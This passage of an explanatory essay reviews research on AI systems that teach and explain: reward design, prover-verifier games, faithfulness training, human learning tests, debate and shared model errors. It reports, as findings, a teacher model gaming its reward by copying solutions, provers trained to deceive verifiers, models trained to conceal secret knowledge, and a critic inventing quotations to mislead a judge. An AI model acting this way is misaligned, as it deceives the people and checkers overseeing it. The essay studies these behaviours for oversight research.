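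After learning from 500 film reviews, students matched the teacher on 81.7% of new reviews if they had been given no explanations, 84.8% with explanations from the best standard method and 91.5% with explanations from the trained explainer. With 2,000 reviews, the best standard method reached 91.5% and the trained explainer 92.8%, so the gap between them shrank from 6.7 points to 1.3. On photographs, the trained explainer improved on no explanations by less than two points. Fernandes and colleagues also asked three volunteers which highlighted image regions best matched how they would explain a similar decision. The volunteers preferred the trained explainer's, but the test measured only how plausible the explanations seemed and did not check whether they helped anyone learn.

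Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a language model to write explanations. The teacher receives a problem together with its solution and explains how to get from one to the other. A student model then scores the explanation:

$$r=\text{student's grasp of the solution}-\lambda\times\text{student's surprise at the explanation}$$

Grasp is the probability the student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. Surprise compares the probability the teacher assigns to each word of the explanation, given the solution, with the probability the student assigns to it, given only the problem. The teacher writes 64 explanations of each problem, and training makes explanations like the higher-scoring ones more common.

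Without the surprise penalty, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. Language models tend to repeat text from their input, so the student assigned the solution a very high probability. The table shows the average score of students trained on different explanations across three tests of maths and science. The students and the teacher each had 7 billion parameters.

| What the student learned from | Average score |
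|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.2% |
| Teacher trained without the surprise penalty | 34.1% |
| Edited reasoning by DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) | 46.6% |
| Teacher trained with the full reward | 49.5% |

The trained teacher's lead over DeepSeek R1 is small. On one test, which has only 30 problems, its students solved just one more than R1's. But the same teacher raised the score of a student with 32 billion parameters from 53.2% to 73.2%, so a model can usefully teach a much larger one if someone gives it the solutions.

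The reward measures how well the student understands while it can see the explanation, so it resembles the practice scores that proved misleading in the Turkish school experiment. Cetin and colleagues tested whether the reward also predicts learning. They sorted explanations into 16 sets by reward and trained a student on each set. Students trained on higher-reward sets tended to do better (a correlation of 0.89).

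The surprise penalty could make it harder to teach knowledge in M minus H. It favours steps the student might have thought of anyway, and a new idea is surprising by definition. A teacher trained this way might learn to leave out ideas like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop move.

### Rewarding explanations that are easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get primary-school maths problems right. The model became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling which solutions were right.

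The researchers then made the model play a game against a much smaller one. The large model, the prover, writes solutions, and the small one, the verifier, estimates whether each is right. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In its "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. The verifier then trains on both kinds, using the known answers. Over repeated rounds, helpful solutions should become easy to tell apart from sneaky ones.

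As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the model's original solutions, although the model now solved far more problems. But it got only about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% when training rewarded only correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The same training also made the model better at deceiving. People seemed to miss more errors in the sneaky solutions from later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot study behind this result may have been flawed. They also trained new provers solely to fool the verifiers. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable for several rounds, while those a hundredth of its size were not fooled after the first round.

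The game worked only within a range of capability gaps. Verifiers with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power gave similar results. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Badly chosen training settings could also explain the failures. If people are too far behind an AI in some subject, training it against a checker at their level may therefore fail.

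Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions gave the same answer as the originals 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed (56.9% against 57.0%). Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3% accuracy, a far larger loss of accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues had found. They suggest this was partly because their prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

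The rewriting model only has to reach the same answer, so it can invent a new method. That is fine for checking the answer, but it may hide the method a learner wants. Both games also need problems with known answers, and these may not exist for knowledge that only a machine has. The mathematics of such games also often relies on a checker more dependable than a human. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses checking to train a model or assumes the checker is correct. The paper instead allows for human mistakes.

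### Rewarding explanations that match the model

Training can also reward faithfulness directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) give the example of Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan did this, a model answers that Jordan wanted to help. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the added word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

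| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
| The word made no difference | Reward 0 | Reward 1 |

The inserted text changed the answer in half the cases, so a model that always or never mentions it gets only half the reward.

Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters each and measured the correlation between whether a cue influenced a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. For inserted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 for the Llama model and 0.607 for the Qwen model. If a model leaves out cues that influenced its answer as often as it mentions cues that didn't, a correlation of 0.664 means its explanations are right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

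The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of factors. After training on inserted words, the Llama model reached a correlation of only 0.178 on opinions, or about 59% right. Training on opinions didn't help it with inserted words, and the Qwen model showed no comparable transfer. A teacher trained this way might report only the influences its developers thought to test.

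Noticing an influence and mentioning it also turned out to be separate skills. Models trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer learned to do so, but still left it out of their explanations. (Cheah and colleagues report identical scores on opinions for this training and for the reward above, so one pair of figures may be a mistake.)

The reward made explanations shorter, especially when the model judged that the insertion hadn't mattered. A short explanation is less likely to mention the wrong word, but it also gives a learner less information. The model could invent the rest of the explanation without affecting the reward. Cheah and colleagues also labelled the insertions by whether they mattered only once, before training, so the labels could have become outdated as the model's behaviour changed.

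Outdated labels may do less harm than expected. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict how their answers would change if a hint or other cue were removed. The labels described the model's behaviour before training, and that behaviour then shifted slightly. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for quiz questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. If this holds for richer explanations, developers could update a teacher without relabelling all its explanations.

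This worked only when training also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo, Ruis and colleagues also changed activity inside the trained model. Changes that shifted its answers tended to shift its explanations too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 when the model was trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answers and explanations had come to depend on some of the same internal activity.

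Training seems to transfer more easily to a new style of explanation than to a new kind of factor. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. For the smaller of their two models, blanking out the word it named changed its judgement of a tweet's sentiment 12% of the time before training and 30% afterwards, close to the 34% for the training labels. Training on one style of explanation, such as naming the word, also improved others, such as rewriting the text to reverse the answer.

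These methods measure only how the input affects the output. Li, Guo and colleagues, whose models described their own internal activity better than most other models did, instead took their training labels from inside the model. Some labels were descriptions in words, and others were results of experiments. In one experiment, they ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed. The explaining model had to predict the result.

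Labels of this second kind could suit M minus H, because people can record what happens when an idea is replaced without having a name for it. The verbal labels come from existing interpretability tools, so a model trained to match them may also learn the tools' mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the unchanged original, so the copy learned to describe the original rather than itself.

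### Finding what the learner gets wrong

An explanation can be true, checkable and faithful and still miss what is confusing the learner. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cook about to put a raw egg in a microwave. Telling the cook to use a pot keeps the egg from bursting, but explaining that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell also teaches the cook to pierce a potato before microwaving it.

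The SENSEI system starts from a written model of an expert's knowledge, divided into components such as what each object is and what each action does. It compares the learner's actions with the expert's, estimates which components the learner has wrong, and works out what the learner believes instead. It then gives tips about those components only.

SENSEI learned from simulated students. To create each one, the researchers altered one component of the expert's knowledge, for example by swapping salt and sugar, and had a planning program act on the altered version. Training penalised SENSEI for missing the altered component and for changing any of the others. Although each training student had a single misconception, SENSEI could also diagnose students with two or three.

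A reward based only on finding misconceptions would be easy to game. In a simulated soup kitchen, a baseline that flagged components at random corrected 92.5% of the students' misconceptions, but fewer than 4% of its corrections were needed. SENSEI corrected 83%, and 65% of its corrections were needed.

Hiranaka and colleagues then tested SENSEI on 20 people playing a version of the kitchen game. They created two gaps in each person's knowledge by withholding instructions, such as how to open a locked door. SENSEI found and corrected 89.5% of the gaps, and 55.5% of its corrections were needed. The overlap between people's actions and the expert's rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on the second attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants rated the system's helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5, even though they received almost as many unhelpful tips per session (1.64) as helpful ones (1.90).

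The study had no control group, and people would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway. Supplying an instruction that the researchers had withheld is also easier than correcting a false belief someone has held for years. SENSEI depends on a written model of the expert's knowledge, and writing that model would be most of the work for a concept that exists only as activity in a network. Hiranaka and colleagues add that judging everyone against one expert could penalise valid alternative strategies.

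### Why no single signal is enough

Each signal measures only part of faithful teaching. In the h3 example, a tutor could score well on any one of them without passing on what the engine knows.

| What training rewards | A lesson that scores well but falls short |
|---|---|
| The learner's later performance | The student learns to guard g4, which wins games but wasn't the engine's reason |
| Checkability | The student can confirm that h3 works here but couldn't have found it |
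| Faithfulness | The tutor accurately describes the engine's evaluation in terms the student can't use |
| A correct picture of the learner | The tutor finds the student's mistake but corrects it with a false rule |

Developers can combine the signals, but improving one can worsen another. Making solutions checkable lowered accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' game, and rewarding faithfulness shortened the explanations in Cheah and colleagues' study. If developers add the scores together, a tutor can also offset a low faithfulness score by making its explanation very easy to learn.

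A stricter reward could require a minimum score on every signal, though this may be harder to train with. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of their game in which a helpful solution with the wrong answer got a fixed penalty, however convincing it was. This version worked less well than one that put more weight on convincing the verifier. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly became different in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

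### The limits of simulated students

Researchers train teachers on simulated students mainly because using people would take too long. Cetin and colleagues scored about 128,000 explanations in a single training run. At ten minutes each, people would have needed more than 21,000 hours. Pruthi and colleagues make a similar point about testing, noting that an earlier study could give each human student only 16 or 32 examples, too few to detect most differences between methods of explanation.

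But the result can depend heavily on the simulated student. Pruthi and colleagues gave human experts' explanations to two versions of the same model, trained on 600 film reviews. One version learned to pay attention to the words the experts had highlighted, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5%. The other learned to predict the highlights as a second task, and its accuracy fell to 75.2%. A test with only the second version would have suggested that the explanations didn't help.

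Training makes this worse, because a teacher model adapts to whatever its student responds to. When Cetin and colleagues' teacher model copied out solutions, it exploited language models' tendency to repeat text, which is weaker in people. People also forget, get bored and arrive with ideas of their own, and a reward based on a simulated student doesn't account for this unless the developers build it in. Simply telling a model to act like a weak student doesn't work well, as the results for GPT-5 and other models on the exam questions showed. SENSEI's simulated students also act rationally on their mistaken beliefs, whereas a person may know a rule and still make a mistake applying it.

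Simulated students can be useful. Kirchner and colleagues found, to their surprise, that solutions small verifiers could check also became easier for people to check. SENSEI's results with people were broadly similar to its results in simulation, although the researchers had created the gaps in both cases. Simulation seems most trustworthy when people and models need the same thing from an explanation, such as a short calculation they can follow.

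A practical compromise would be to use simulated students to reject most of the bad explanations, then have people learn from a sample of the rest. Where people learned much less than the simulated students did, developers could correct the reward before training the teacher further.

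## Checking that the learner was taught and not persuaded

Developers can compare people with simulated students only if they can measure what people learned. Michie's criterion, that people can use what a program has learned, suggests testing what people can do after a lesson. But a good score can also come from practice, knowing what kind of answer to expect, or trusting the AI. Researchers can rule these out with control groups and further tests.

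### Building the test

Suppose a chess tutor teaches players an idea, and four weeks later the players try to solve new positions without the tutor. Players will do badly if they could only follow the tutor's advice, or if they understood the idea but have since forgotten it. Most of the experiments on chosen examples, and the study with the grandmasters, had no such delay.

Learners also have to be tested with the explanation out of sight. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested people with and without an explanation in front of them. Some saw rules, and others saw weights, which state how much each factor counts. Scores fell when people lost access to the rules but not significantly when they lost access to the weights, so the paper suggests that rules are harder to recall than to read. On mushroom data, people did better with rules than with weights while they could see them (78.7% against 65.6%).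 On wine data, people who had seen weights did better without the explanation (72.3% against 63.9%). Testing people only with the explanation in view could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong way to teach.

To find out what caused any improvement, researchers can randomly assign players to four groups. The scores below are invented.

| Group | What the players get | New positions solved four weeks later |
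|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | Practice positions | 25% |
| Answers only | The same positions with the tutor's moves | 36% |
| Wrong explanations | The moves, each with a fluent but false reason | 33% |
| Tutor's explanations | The moves, each with the tutor's reason | 46% |

If the first group had also scored 46%, practice or an easy test would explain the result. The 11-point gap between the first two groups is what players gain from seeing the moves, including a general sense of what kind of move to look for. The tutor's explanations add another 10 points.

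The group with wrong explanations tests whether the content of the explanations matters, since any explanation might help by making players look at the position for longer. If players given false reasons had also scored 46%, we could not attribute that score to the tutor's reasons. Researchers should also ask players how convincing they found the lesson. If the false reasons convince as many players as the real ones, finding a lesson convincing is no evidence that its reasons are true.

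The false explanations need to match the real ones in length and tone. For ideas that nobody understands yet, researchers could attach the tutor's explanation of one position to a different position and use an engine to check that it doesn't fit the new position. They should correct the false explanations after the study.

### Judging the AI's answers and predicting them

A player who has learned an idea should be better at noticing when the AI gets it wrong. Researchers can test this by showing players a mix of good and bad moves recommended by the AI and asking which they would accept. Suppose players accept 60% of the good moves and 50% of the bad ones before the lesson. If they accept 80% and 70% afterwards, the lesson has made them more trusting but no better at telling the moves apart. If they accept 80% and 30%, they have become better at telling good moves from bad. Researchers could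 get bad moves from a very strong engine by taking those it chooses after one second of search but rejects after an hour.

Players could pass all these tests with an idea that is true but played no part in the AI's choice. To detect this, researchers can ask players to predict what the AI will do in new positions. Strong players can often do this by finding the best move, so the test needs positions where that isn't enough. These could be positions where the AI consistently chooses one of two equally good moves, or where it makes a mistake that follows from how it evaluates positions.

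As in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, players should predict the AI's choices first without its explanation and then with it, because they can't forget an explanation once they have read it. Another group should get a different model's explanation of the same move. If that group predicts the AI equally well, the AI's own explanation probably taught players only about chess in general, not about how this AI chooses.

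### How many players a study needs

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% before their lesson to about 46% afterwards. Suppose a new study expects those scores from an untaught group and a taught group. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Each group then needs about this many puzzle attempts:

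$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.436}{0.0441}\approx 78$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.25 and $p_2$ is 0.46. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power.

At 12 puzzles each, seven players per group would supply 78 attempts. But the formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and a strong player tends to do well on all 12. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of attempts by

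$$1+(m-1)r$$

where m is the number of puzzles per player and r is the correlation between two attempts by the same player. If r is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1, and each group needs 164 attempts, or 14 players. Giving each player 24 puzzles would reduce this only to 11 players, so recruiting more players helps more than setting more puzzles.

That is enough to detect the whole effect of the lesson. Testing whether the explanations helped is harder, because it means comparing 46% with the 36% scored by players who saw only the answers. This takes 376 independent attempts per group, or about 66 players once the correlation is included, so four groups would need 264 players. Three of the four players Schut and colleagues tested were rated above 2700, which only a few dozen people in the world are, so a full study would have to use weaker players. Adjusting for each player's score on a test before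 the lesson would reduce the number needed somewhat, because it removes some of the variation in skill.

### Planting knowledge in the teacher

These tests are easier to interpret when researchers know what the AI knows. They can ensure this by training a model to use a fact or rule of their choice, and then check whether its lessons convey it.

Researchers could build an experiment from the example of the classifier that might use ears or pupils to tell cats from dogs. They could invent two kinds of animal, so that people start with no rule of their own. They could then train one tutor to sort the animals by ear shape and another by pupil shape, using pictures where both rules give the same answer. Each tutor would teach a group of people, who would then sort pictures where the rules disagree. If the second tutor's students sort by pupils, they have learned the rule their tutor uses. If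 they sort by ears, the tutor has taught them a plausible rule in place of its own.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment with people, but researchers have planted knowledge in models and tried to extract it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word such as "gold", the second followed a coded instruction, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman.

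The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required that knowledge. The trained models did much better than untrained ones, and about as well as untrained ones that had been told the secret. A weaker model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The best methods, which used only the text a trained model produced, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but did much worse for the secret word.

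Tools that read the models' internal activity also helped the auditor, though less. When Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to untrained models as a control, the auditor got almost no help, so the useful information had come from the planted secret. The tools had looked unrealistically good in an earlier draft of the study because two kinds of model had trained on little besides their secret, which left unusually strong traces of it in their activity. Mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into their training data corrected this. Anyone who plants knowledge to test a teacher needs a similar precaution, or the knowledge may be much easier to find than anything a model learns in ordinary training.

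*Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to testing explanations. It trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to give particular weights to attributes when making choices, as someone choosing a flat might care twice as much about light as about size. The models' reported weights correlated with the weights they used, and training on accurate reports improved the match. Models that hadn't been trained to use these weights gave reports almost unrelated to them, so the trained models weren't just guessing what anyone would prefer. The study didn't test whether a person could use the reports to learn to make the same choices.

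A newer paper, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), studies Qwen3 models that conceal facts about sensitive topics because of how their developers trained them. Several methods recovered the facts, and the best ones also worked on more capable open models. This concealment is more realistic than a secret planted in one round of training, and researchers can still check the answers because they already know the facts.

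Getting a secret out of a model that hides it is harder than learning from a willing tutor, but a word or a fact is much easier to pass on than a chess strategy. Planted knowledge is also something people already have, usually in a form they can write down. If a tutor can't teach a planted rule, it probably can't teach an idea from M minus H either, but success with the planted rule would not show that it can.

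### When no person knows the answer

In some subjects a machine can check the lesson. Lean can check a mathematical claim, and a chess player can play a position out against an engine. The engine can also score any move the player chooses, giving credit for good alternatives that the grandmasters' test counted as wrong.

Neither check covers the reasons behind an answer. If the chess engine that taught the lesson also marks the test, players get credit for repeating its mistakes, so a different engine should mark it. Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean or a chess engine to check answers.

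Another approach is to practise on questions that experts can answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses an AI that is better than ordinary people at a task but worse than experts. The non-experts get what they can from the AI without expert help, and then the experts judge the result. If a method works reliably here, people have some reason to trust it when there are no experts.

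In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. People answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. They could ask a chatbot for help but knew it was unreliable.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
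|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, with its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. Even when their combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions. The experiment was also small, with results from four people per task after Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't be possible if nobody knew it.

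Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without enough programming expertise direct a model that writes software requirements, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the result.

Both studies measure what people achieve with the AI at hand. To measure teaching, researchers would take the AI away before the test. For example, the AI could teach club chess players an idea that grandmasters know well, and the grandmasters would check the explanations and the players' reasoning only at the end. This test would probably overstate how well the AI teaches its own ideas, because a language model can imitate what people have written about ideas they already understand.

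### A second model that argues back

A learner who can't find the flaw in an explanation might recognise it if someone pointed it out. If a chess player is taught that h3 prepares a pawn storm, a second model could show a line in which the advance exposes White's king and loses. The player could then check that line on the board.

This idea comes from research on debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people answer two-choice questions about stories they had not read, while the models had the full text. People got 60% right without help, 78% with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate.

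When language models were the judges, a more persuasive single adviser made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. Added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer than the wrong one.

But a program checked whether the debaters' quotations came from the story, an advantage few teachers have. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater could have invented a different story. The models also differed from the judges only in having read the text. A learner who lacks the concepts needed to follow an argument has a harder problem.

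Later results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. This supports debate, although the debate group started lower, and chance could explain the difference between the two final scores.

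The study also included a kind of transfer test. For example, someone might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted existing supersonic airliners or only supported research, and then answer a question about a supersonic aircraft's accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% (95% interval 49% to 67%) on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because people did about as well on the related question as others did on the claim they had read about. But the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the study was too small to tell. Debate may help people choose an answer without teaching them much that they can use elsewhere.

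The second model also has to know enough to help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken. These conditions for when a critic helps are only a reasonable guess, since there were just five combinations. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so one independent critique may be enough for a lesson.

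A critic can also mislead a learner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes an experiment on maths problems in which the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning. The critic learned to invent quotations or falsely claim that the other model had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. A learner who can't check the critic's claims could be misled by the same tricks.

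### Errors that two models share

A second model can't correct a mistake that it also makes. If two language models had both learned from chess manuals that a pawn storm is a good reason for h3, the one acting as critic would not object. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

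Adding more models doesn't solve this. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer. But a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same one is

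$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At 0.26, both models in the example would still accept 8.2%. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller, and it disappeared with another method of reading the models' activity. A more accurate critic is therefore likely to help more than one from a different company.

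Researchers can detect some errors that two models share, even when nobody knows the right answer, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. For example, they can ask about "61 is smaller than 72" in one and "61 is larger than 72" in another. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Up to 37% of the claims that both models endorsed were false, and contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were false.

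The check misses models that are consistently wrong. Two models that both accept "61 is larger than 72" and reject the opposite would pass it just as two correct models would. Training models to be consistent could therefore remove contradictions without correcting the errors.
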